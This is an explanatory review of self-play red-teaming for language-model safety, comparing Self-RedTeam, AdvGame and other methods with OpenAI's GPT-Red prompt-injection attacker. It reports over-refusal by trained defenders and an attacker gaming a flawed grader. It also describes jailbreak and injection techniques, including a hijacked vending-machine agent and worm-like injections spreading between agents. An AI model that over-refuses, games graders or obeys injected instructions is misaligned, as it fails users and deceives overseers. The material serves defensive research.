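Self-play beats defender-only training on WildJailbreak every time, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On HarmBench, the difference ranges from 3.9 points in favour of self-play to 0.7 against it. On DAN, the two are within a point of each other for four of the five models. Self-play should look best on WildJailbreak, because training used that dataset's plain prompts as seeds and testing used its disguised ones. An attacker that learns to disguise the plain prompts will probably produce something like the disguised ones.

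Without SFT, self-play also has the lower HarmBench score on all five models, by 3 to 6 points. Its advantage therefore extends beyond WildJailbreak, but much of its advantage on other benchmarks disappears in the version Liu and colleagues recommend.

For the ordinary Llama model, self-play with SFT hardly beat the defender-only control. It did 4.5 points better on WildJailbreak but slightly worse on HarmBench and DAN. It was also slightly less useful, with an AlpacaEval score of 21.4, compared with 22.6 for the control and 24.7 for the original model. Across eight Llama checkpoints, the WildJailbreak figure varied by about 8 points either side of its average, so the 4.5-point difference could easily be chance.

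Self-play adds little training time. Adding the attacker lengthened training for Qwen2.5-7B, including SFT, from about 2.6 hours to 3, and it made no difference to the training time for Llama.

### Freezing the attacker

Paulus and colleagues ran the test that Liu and colleagues left out. In one version of AdvGame, they trained the attacker only to format its prompts correctly, so it kept writing new disguised prompts for the defender but never learned which ones worked. All the models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

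| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with a frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame with a learning attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame with a learning attacker, without moving averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Compared with letting the attacker learn, freezing it roughly doubled attack success on WildJailbreak and raised it by about half on DAN, but barely changed it on HarmBench. Training against the frozen attacker still achieved 87% of the improvement seen with the learning attacker on WildJailbreak, 82% on DAN and 99% on HarmBench. The defender was about equally useful in both versions.

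This is the best evidence in these studies that a learning attacker helps, though much less than the comparison with the original model suggests. A language model that hasn't been trained to attack can already disguise requests in many ways, and a defender can evidently learn a lot from those. The HarmBench figure may understate the benefit of a learning attacker, since at 5% there was little left to improve. The WildJailbreak figure may overstate it, because AdvGame's seeds also come from that dataset.

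Using moving averages of the models to write the prompts and answers mattered far more. When Paulus and colleagues used the current models instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5%, much worse than with a frozen attacker, so a learning attacker is of little use if the training is unstable.

All of this evidence comes from one ablation with one 7-billion-parameter model. The 8-point difference on WildJailbreak is probably real, but a replication would help, particularly since checkpoints of Self-RedTeam varied by about as much.

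### A competitor tests Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues also compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. They used the released Self-RedTeam checkpoint for Qwen but trained the Llama version themselves with the public code.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
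| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |

In tests on Qwen, the rival team of Paulus and colleagues confirmed most of what Liu and colleagues reported. Self-RedTeam nearly halved attack success on HarmBench and cut it by about 40% on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The exception is DAN, where Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% and Paulus and colleagues found no change. The two teams used different graders, which may explain the discrepancy.

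The Llama results look much worse for Self-RedTeam, with AlpacaEval down from 29.9 to 13.1, but they should carry less weight. Liu and colleagues saw a drop of only 3 points with their own Llama model, and MMLU, the test of exam knowledge, hardly moved. Paulus and colleagues may have started Self-RedTeam from a Llama with its refusals removed, which they also tested. That model gets 65.5 on MMLU and 59.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, close to the 64.8 and 60.9 of their Self-RedTeam model and below the original Llama's 69.3 and 71.7. If so, part of the loss came from the starting model rather than from self-play. That wouldn't explain the whole fall on AlpacaEval, where the version without refusals still scores 27.2.

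Attacks succeed less often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam in seven of the eight comparisons. But both methods use a learning attacker, and AdvGame also uses a much larger judge, more compute and a different training loss, so this result doesn't show whether a learning attacker helps.

### Do attackers keep finding new tricks?

The case for a learning attacker depends on the variety of its attacks, and attackers tend to repeat one tactic when the defender is frozen. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, accounted for 86% of them. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Variety can be measured as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the tactic distribution in bits. This is the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied.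 It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with a frozen defender.

Self-play here mostly prevented a collapse in the variety of attacks. Five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of the attacks, and they were only about 4% more varied in meaning than those of the untrained starting model.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, found much the same when they trained three separate models in turn: an attacker, a defender and a judge. The attacker's variety score was 0.59 in the full loop and 0.16 when it trained alone. Without the loop and without a penalty for repetition, the score was 0.004. That last attacker succeeded 98% of the time against a weak model but 0.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, so it had learned only a weakness specific to the first model.

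Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always keep attacks varied, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attacker's variety collapsed even though the defender was learning too, and that two recent remedies failed to prevent it. They suspect that this limits how well the defender copes with unfamiliar attacks. They blame the collapse on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they use to train both sides, which compares several attempts at the same task. So whether co-training keeps attacks varied seems to depend on the training algorithm.

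None of these comparisons measures how the variety of attacks affects the defender. For example, Tan and colleagues found that the attacker became repetitive when they took it out of the loop, but they never trained a defender against that attacker.

### Attacks aimed at the trained model

Ready-made attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that generate attacks against the trained model itself. PAIR has a language model rewrite its prompt in response to each reply, AutoDAN generates readable prompts by mutation and selection, and X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns of conversation. For Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%.

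Conversations were a different matter. X-Teaming succeeded on 38 of 50 harmful requests before training and 33 after. On the 7-billion-parameter model it went from 44 to 40. What Self-RedTeam learns from single prompts seems to carry over to conversations only weakly, at least for the larger models. (On the 3-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 44 to 31.)

AdvGame did better against attacks similar to those it trained on. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and the rate fell from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP, which searches a tree of possible prompts. AdvGame's own attacker still succeeded 11.3% of the time against the defender it had trained with, given ten tries per request. Surprisingly, GCG's success rate also fell, from 61.6% to 25.3%, even though AdvGame's training leaves out the kind of meaningless strings that GCG finds using the model's internals. Self-RedTeam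 reduced GCG's rate to 23.4%.

Neither team ran these adaptive attacks on its control models, so nobody knows whether training against a frozen attacker, or on plain requests alone, would have given the same protection. The comparison matters because adaptive attacks are the ones a learning attacker should prepare the defender for.

Even the improvements over the original models warrant some caution. Work on adaptive attacks implies that a model's resistance to the attacks researchers have tried does not limit how successful an attacker could be after studying the finished defence and designing an attack for it.

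### Remembering old failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, report by far the lowest attack success rates. Their method, Safety Self-Play, uses one model in both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, and adds a store of past failures. If the attacker fails on a harmful goal, the goal goes into the store. If the defender gives way to a prompt, the prompt goes in. Training then returns to the stored items with the highest value of

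$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often training has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the store and $c=\sqrt2$. The first term favours items the model still gets wrong, and the second favours ones it has rarely revisited. An item leaves the store once its reward reaches 0.5.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate over six kinds of attack fell from 78% to 2%. Without the store it fell to 5%, and with two separate models instead of one it fell to 6%. The last result contradicts Paulus and colleagues' argument that sharing a model weakens the training. But both altered versions still achieved nearly all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues tested neither a frozen attacker nor plain safety training on their 5,000 harmful goals, so their ablations show which kind of self-play works best in their set-up,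 but not whether self-play was needed.

The absolute numbers are also hard to compare across papers, because the requests, settings and graders differ. PAIR succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 30.5% of the time according to Liu and colleagues, 45.0% according to Paulus and colleagues and 80.4% according to Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also report a GCG success rate of 1.7% after training, compared with roughly 25% for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on the same starting model. They don't say whether they reran GCG's search against each trained model. If they reused old strings, the attack would be much easier to resist.

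TriPlay-RL has a similar gap in its evidence, because Tan and colleagues don't compare its defender with one that had the same amount of training against a frozen attacker. They do compare it with its starting point and with other models. Over ten rounds, attack success on Qwen3-14B fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another.

### Safety bought with refusals

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests, so these figures mean little without knowing how often it refuses harmless ones. The clearest example is a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO. On Llama, its attack success rate was below 2% on HarmBench, WildJailbreak, DAN and WildGuardTest, lower on all four than Self-RedTeam or the other versions of AdvGame. But it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. Self-RedTeam without written reasoning also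 refused many of these prompts on Llama, answering 52.8%.

The main version of AdvGame is less extreme, but on Llama it still refused 30% of these prompts. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer, the share it answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The model had apparently learned to tolerate alarming words but still refused harmless prompts written like typical attacks. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing harmless decoys, and suggest adding ready-made ones. If they are right, both the defender's usefulness and its safety depend on the attacker's skill.

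Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, so its reward doesn't discourage refusing everything. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the trained models refused about a quarter of the safe requests. Wang and colleagues report that four other defences refused more, 28% to 36%, but give no figure for the untrained models. Training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 1.6 to 6.9 points on six tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and Llama-3-8B's score on school arithmetic by 9.2 points.

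These losses don't seem inevitable. AdvGame left MMLU scores almost unchanged, and the TriPlay-RL defenders lost at most 2.2 points on any test of programming, science or mathematics, and gained on some. Tan and colleagues think their defenders kept these abilities because they earned nothing for a bare refusal and a point for a safe, helpful answer. However, none of their four general-ability tests measures over-refusal.

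Compared with methods that have no attacker model, self-play also does best on usefulness. Paulus and colleagues tested two such methods that work on a model's internal activations, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Both were about as safe as AdvGame on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. They were far safer on DAN, where attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, against 42% for AdvGame on Llama. But they scored 22.1 and 20.7 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, while AdvGame scored 41.0, though the starting models were slightly different versions of Llama. A developer who cared only about resisting known attacks might not need an attacker model.

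### More robust, but how far beyond the seeds?

Attacker-defender self-play has no reference answers to surpass, so only two senses of "beyond the seed data" apply. One is getting more out of the same data than simpler training does. Self-play does this when compared with training on the same starting prompts without an attacker. The frozen-attacker test suggests that the attacker's learning contributes a modest part of the gain.

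Reliability in situations that the seeds don't cover is harder to establish. The defenders resist many disguises that weren't in their training, including ones from attack methods that training didn't use, but the harms behind the disguises are mostly of kinds that training covered. Liu and colleagues took both seeds and test prompts from WildJailbreak, as did Paulus and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on part of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and tested their attackers on another part. Wang and colleagues drew some of their training goals from HarmBench and also tested on it, though they removed any goals that appeared in both sets. The tests therefore measure robustness to new wordings better than robustness to new kinds of harm.

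The defenders in these studies are also small open models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and other models graded most of the results. Larger models may start with a wider range of disguises, which would make a frozen attacker more useful, or they may be better at developing new ones, which would favour a learning attacker. Experiments on small models can't show which effect is stronger.

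Self-play has made these models more robust to disguised versions of requests they already refused. But a defender that fails against 42% of DAN prompts, or against 40 of 50 attacks made patiently over a conversation, is not reliable even on familiar harms. A developer would still need additional safeguards against other kinds of attack.

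## What happened when a frontier laboratory used self-play at scale?

Most attacker-defender experiments have used small open models and at most a few days of computing. In July 2026, OpenAI published the results of a far larger run, in which it trained a model named GPT-Red to attack other models and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its flagship at the time. GPT-5.6 resists those attacks much better than earlier models do. It is less clear how much self-play contributed to this improvement, because OpenAI's controlled comparison used a smaller model and GPT-Red wrote the attacks for most of the tests.

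### Prompt injection

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. OpenAI trains its models to respect an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions have the most authority, followed by the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally any text the model reads through a tool, such as a web page or an email.

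In a direct injection, the user tries to override the system's or the developer's instructions, for example by talking a shop's chatbot into revealing a secret discount code. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. She has done nothing unusual and may never find out. The more a model can do for its user, the more damage such an email can cause.

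A program can usually check whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by testing whether the assistant forwarded the emails, so nobody has to decide which of two answers is better. This makes prompt injection much more like the programming tasks in Absolute Zero than like the letter of condolence.

### One round of training

*GPT-Red* describes a round of self-play as follows:

1. A program picks a task, one of several defenders, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.
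2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text that it may change.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version. Training discards the practice attempts.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
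5. A program inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame write their prompts without trying them out first. Using an attacker it hadn't trained for the task, OpenAI found that revising one attack step by step worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of queries to the defender.

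Requiring the defender to finish its task also deals with two problems of the academic games, because a defender gets no credit for stopping work whenever it reads something odd or for answering in gibberish. The rewards for the two sides are usually not exact opposites, a design Paulus and colleagues recommended.

The validity checks stop GPT-Red from winning in ways that no real attacker could. GPT-Red may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it can't change the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the length or format of the attack. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content out of a model. For jailbreaks, the checks reject any attack that already contains the harmful content and only asks for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

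But a learning attacker will also look for mistakes in the checks. In one task, the system's instructions banned emojis and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program evidently counted Chinese characters as banned symbols, so the defender failed for answering a reasonable request. *GPT-Red* describes such tricks as common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions that later versions of these tasks improved the grading to remove ambiguities and make it harder to exploit.

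### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks because the reward favored doing so. Suppose a trick works 90% of the time against one defender and 10% of the time against eight others. An attacker that faces only the first defender can use the trick every time and succeed in 90% of rounds. If it faces all nine equally often, the same trick succeeds in only 19% of rounds, so the attacker does better by probing each defender and adapting. Adding defenders helps only if they have different weaknesses, since the attacker would still settle on a trick that fooled all nine.

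OpenAI trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, so the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. OpenAI trained the final attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defenders, including its most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5.

Updating the defenders also matters. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were more likely to repeat themselves and did worse against unfamiliar models, much as Liu and colleagues found. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was improving rather than just cycling through the same strategies.

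### Turning ordinary tasks into practice

Testing whether a model resists a malicious email requires an inbox and some work for the model to do in it. OpenAI adapted most of these settings from a large collection of tasks it already had for training its models' general abilities, such as researching a question on the web, managing a calendar or fixing a program. A program converts each task by interrupting the model as it reads something from outside and letting GPT-Red edit that material. For tasks that involve screenshots or scanned documents, GPT-Red makes an image instead. The variety of attacks can therefore grow as OpenAI trains its models to do more kinds of work.

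GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, and describes this as the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the released models don't share parameters with a trained attacker.

### Does the attacker's learning matter at this scale?

OpenAI ran the frozen-attacker test that most academic papers leave out, and added a useful middle case. It trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker:

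- a frozen language model with instructions to attack
- the same kind of frozen model, with the ability to try attacks on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust against direct injections it had not trained on. The middle case separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of practice, which alone makes an attacker much stronger. The result agrees with the ablation by Paulus and colleagues and extends it to stronger models and a different kind of attack. However, the comparison covers only direct injections, and a frozen attacker has the advantage of needing no training.

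Practice also improved results in a test of the attackers themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack AI agents with indirect injections. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios and ran its own attackers against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without practice, it did about as well as the human contestants. It did much better with practice, and GPT-Red did better still. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

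GPT-Red also worked against a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red through self-play, then used the attacks it generated to train GPT-5.6, alongside many other tasks. GPT-5.6 was therefore not a player in the self-play game, and the attacker was no longer changing. OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in the same way for earlier models. It hopes to continue the cycle, with each more robust model serving as a tougher opponent for the next attacker. This loop is much slower than the academic games, in which both sides change at every step.

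| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest indirect attacks, unfamiliar sets of tasks, and coding tasks, all held out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the contest's scenarios | GPT-Red, practising on each model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeeded |
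| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People | Resisted all of them |

The grader did record one success for the human attacks, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

GPT-Red wrote both the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and those in several of the tests. High scores on those tests show that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red, but that might not help against an attacker that uses different methods. To make some of the tests harder to pass by familiarity alone, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and it kept all agentic coding tasks out of this robustness training. GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests, which is evidence of reliability beyond the training data, though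 up to half the attacks still worked on the worst of them.

The human-written attacks are the most independent test in the table, but an easy one. They had succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left little room for improvement. The people who wrote them had also never seen GPT-5.6, so they couldn't adapt their attacks to it.

The figure of under 4% is also not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because it is the share of individual attempts that worked, whereas the 84% is a share of scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version. An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in a few weak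 spots, which would make the figure lower than 44%, but it could still be far above 4%. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards that surround its released models.

These results do not show how GPT-5.6 would have done without GPT-Red's attacks, because it differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI published no version that left out only this part of the training. Older tests in the GPT-5.6 card suggest that other changes mattered too. Resistance to known attacks through connected apps such as email rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI first used GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. If the announcement is right, the precursors did not contribute to that increase. Resistance to a harder set of attacks, through search and other tools, improved mostly after GPT-5.2,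 rising from 56.8% for that model to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusals, abilities and jailbreaks

A model could resist injections by ignoring everything it reads, including information its user needs. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that tests found no sign of over-refusal. The paper also lists over-refusal among its measurements, but neither document includes any scores. The claim is plausible because the defender's reward depends on finishing the task. Still, over-refusal was common among the academic defenders, so the scores would be useful.

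Robustness to injections didn't extend to every other kind of attack. On conversations in which an attacker works towards harmful content over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. According to *GPT-Red*, the attacker had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and images. Jailbreaks are also harder to score than injections. A program can check whether a file has left the computer, but OpenAI needs a rubric to judge how close a harmful answer comes to the worst possible one.

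### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI continued the programme with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that resistance to its direct injections reached 99.99%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, matched Astra on direct injections but scored lower on indirect ones.

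The Astra card also includes a test by Gray Swan that didn't rely on GPT-Red. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 27.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. (The version of Astra in this test had safeguards switched on, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them too.)

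The model that resisted every human-written attack from 2025 failed against the 2026 attacks in more than a quarter of the scenarios. For Astra, if 0.21% of attempts succeed, then at most $15\times0.21\%\approx3.2\%$ of scenarios, on average, can contain a success within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's figure is more than twice that. Astra therefore seems more vulnerable to Gray Swan's collection than to GPT-Red, even though GPT-Red had been a far stronger attacker than people were against GPT-5.1. This may be partly because Gray Swan picked its attacks carefully and used different scenarios, but it is also what one would expect if a model learns to resist the kind of attacker it trained with better than other kinds.

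OpenAI did more to address this problem when it tested Astra on jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, and Astra refused most of those requests. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with. These results are better evidence of general robustness than another high score against GPT-Red would be.

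Other laboratories also train models against attacks, but have published less about self-play. *GPT-Red* cites Anthropic as a developer that rewards models for resisting malicious inputs, and lists Google's work on Gemini among earlier efforts that used either untrained attackers or a narrow range of goals and settings. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute in which single attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary doesn't attribute the improvement to any particular training method, so the low rate doesn't show that a laboratory needs self-play to achieve it.

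### The work that people still did

GPT-Red saved OpenAI the work of writing attacks. Human red-teamers need time to design and run each exercise, and OpenAI argues that they can't produce attacks in the number and variety that training requires. OpenAI still employs red-teamers, partly because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

People also set the goals of the attacks, decided which files an outsider could plausibly change, wrote the policies the defender had to uphold, and built and repaired the checks. Converting existing tasks made the settings easier to produce, but people had made those tasks too.

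In a discovery that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, researchers chose the goal of an attack and the attacker models worked out how to achieve it. While training GPT-5.6, the researchers gave attackers like GPT-Red the additional goal of making the defender pass on the injected text, so that it could spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attackers found ways to do this through emails and files. OpenAI has seen no effects outside simulations, as Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, and it now trains new models against such attacks.

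## Where does human judgement still enter, and what if it is wrong?

All the methods described so far need human judgement, but people made most of the judgements earlier, and often about something else, such as which of two older models' answers was better. The table shows where four of the methods get what a person might otherwise supply.

| Method | Prompts | Target answers | Definition of harm | Judge in training | Final evaluation |
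|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Mostly written by ChatGPT | Written by ChatGPT | None stated | None, since the reference answer always wins | Answer keys of standard tests, and GPT-4 for MT-Bench |
| Self-RedTeam | Seeds by GPT-4, half of them rewritten by the model in training | None in the game; the starting model's own answers in the added SFT | The WildGuard classifier's categories | WildGuard | Classifiers, GPT-4o and a GPT-4 model |
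| AdvGame | Seeds by GPT-4, rewritten by a separate attacker | None | The label attached to each seed | A language model with the researchers' written instructions | GPT-4o for safety; answer keys and language models for usefulness |
| GPT-Red | OpenAI's existing training tasks, with attacks by GPT-Red | None, but the defender must finish the user's task | Attack goals, policies and rubrics set by OpenAI | Programs and language models | Attacks by GPT-Red and by people, with a human check of one disputed result |

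People rarely read the finished model's answers in these evaluations. When they did affect the outcome, it was mostly through the prompts and the judge.

### Where the harmful requests came from

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both take their seeds from WildJailbreak, a dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built largely with language models and described in *WildTeaming at Scale*. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and 50,050 harmless ones that look similar. In effect, a request counts as harmful because GPT-4 wrote it when asked for a harmful one.

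People contributed more to the disguises. Jiang and colleagues collected about 16,850 prompts in which real users seemed to be getting round a model's safeguards. They read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole collection and found about 105,000 uses of 5,688 distinct tactics. GPT-4 and another model applied two to seven of these tactics to each plain request to make the disguised requests on which both methods were later tested.

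Jiang and colleagues give "Please diagnose my symptoms and tell me if I have a psychotic disorder" as one example of a harmful request, presumably because they don't want models to make medical diagnoses. But someone who has started hearing voices and can't see a doctor for two months could reasonably want a careful answer, and many people wouldn't call the question harmful.

AdvGame instructs its judge to reward the defender for deflecting every seed in the harmful half of the data, however innocuous the query is. In one worked example, an answer that gives a recipe for chocolate cake scores 0 out of 10, and a vaguer answer scores 6. Because the judge relies on the seed's label, it doesn't have to decide what is harmful, but it also can't correct a bad label.

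### Who taught the classifier

Self-RedTeam's judge does decide what is harmful, so its training matters more. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained this judge, *WildGuard*, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 86,759 items, which were either prompts alone or prompts with answers. Language models wrote about 87% of the items. Most of the rest came from older datasets that people had written, and about 1,900 were prompts from real chats, which OpenAI's automatic moderation tool had labelled.

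For 35,642 of the prompt-answer pairs, the team asked various models either to refuse or to comply, and GPT-4 checked whether the answers matched the intended labels. People then audited a sample of 500 items. The majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful answers. If the sample was representative, people would have overturned the answer label on about 6,400 of those pairs.

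Rao and colleagues used more human labour on the test set, for which three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompts and answers. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often annotators agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers. If chance agreement were 60%, for example, a kappa of 0.50 would mean two annotators agreed 80% of the time. The team kept the majority's label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed.

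WildGuard scored 75.4 for spotting harmful answers on this test, close to GPT-4's 77.3. The score is an F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers that raise an alarm. If the two shares were equal, WildGuard would miss about a quarter of harmful answers, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false. It scored 68.4 on answers to disguised prompts, the kind that self-play produces.

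Some of these mistakes occur in cases where people also disagree. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that others may define harm and refusal differently, and warn that the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

### Removing, reusing and replacing labels

"No new human labels" can mean three different things. A method **removes** a label if no person or model has to make the judgement, as when a program checks whether an assistant forwarded the emails. A method **reuses** old labels if it learns from a model that those labels shaped. SPIN did this by training a model to imitate ChatGPT, because OpenAI's labellers had already influenced how ChatGPT answers. A method **replaces** human labels if a model judges the new cases, which is how AdvGame gets new preference labels throughout training.

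Self-RedTeam replaces new human labels but still depends indirectly on old ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human preferences, GPT-4 checked most of WildGuard's answer labels, and WildGuard now judges the defender. Each step can add mistakes, and no later step corrects them unless people check again.

Removing labels changed the alignment problem least in these methods, because it worked only where success was already easy to define. Even then, someone at OpenAI had to decide that forwarding the emails was a failure. The other two arrangements cover a much wider range of behaviour, but they depend on the earlier human judgements being right.

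### What a wrong judge teaches

A judge's random mistakes are less of a problem than its error rate suggests. The problem is more serious when the judge is usually wrong about certain kinds of request.

Take Self-RedTeam's rewards, with harm and refusal each worth 1 point, and consider one kind of request. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge labels such a request harmful, and $h$ the probability that it labels a full answer harmful. Assume that it always labels refusals harmless. The defender's average rewards are then

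$$\text{refuse: } 2q \qquad\qquad \text{answer: } 2-2q-2h$$

so refusing pays better whenever

$$2q+h>1$$

Suppose the requests really are harmful. If the judge catches 60% of the requests and 60% of the answers, the left side is 1.8, and training pushes the defender towards refusing every time, despite the judge's many mistakes. But if the judge catches only 30% of each, the left side is 0.9, and the defender gets more reward by answering. With enough training, it would answer nearly every time, even though the judge objected to 30% of the answers.

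The reverse happens with harmless requests. If the judge wrongly flags 40% of some kind of harmless question and 30% of the answers, the left side is 1.1, and the defender learns to refuse all such questions. Training turns a judge's tendency into a rule, much as a majority vote does. WildGuard's overall score doesn't show which kinds of request would be affected.

People also have blind spots, and labellers given the same instructions may share them. But in self-play, one classifier scores the defender's answers thousands of times, while those answers and the attacker's prompts keep changing. If some way of phrasing a harmful answer gets past the classifier, the defender has many chances to find it during training.

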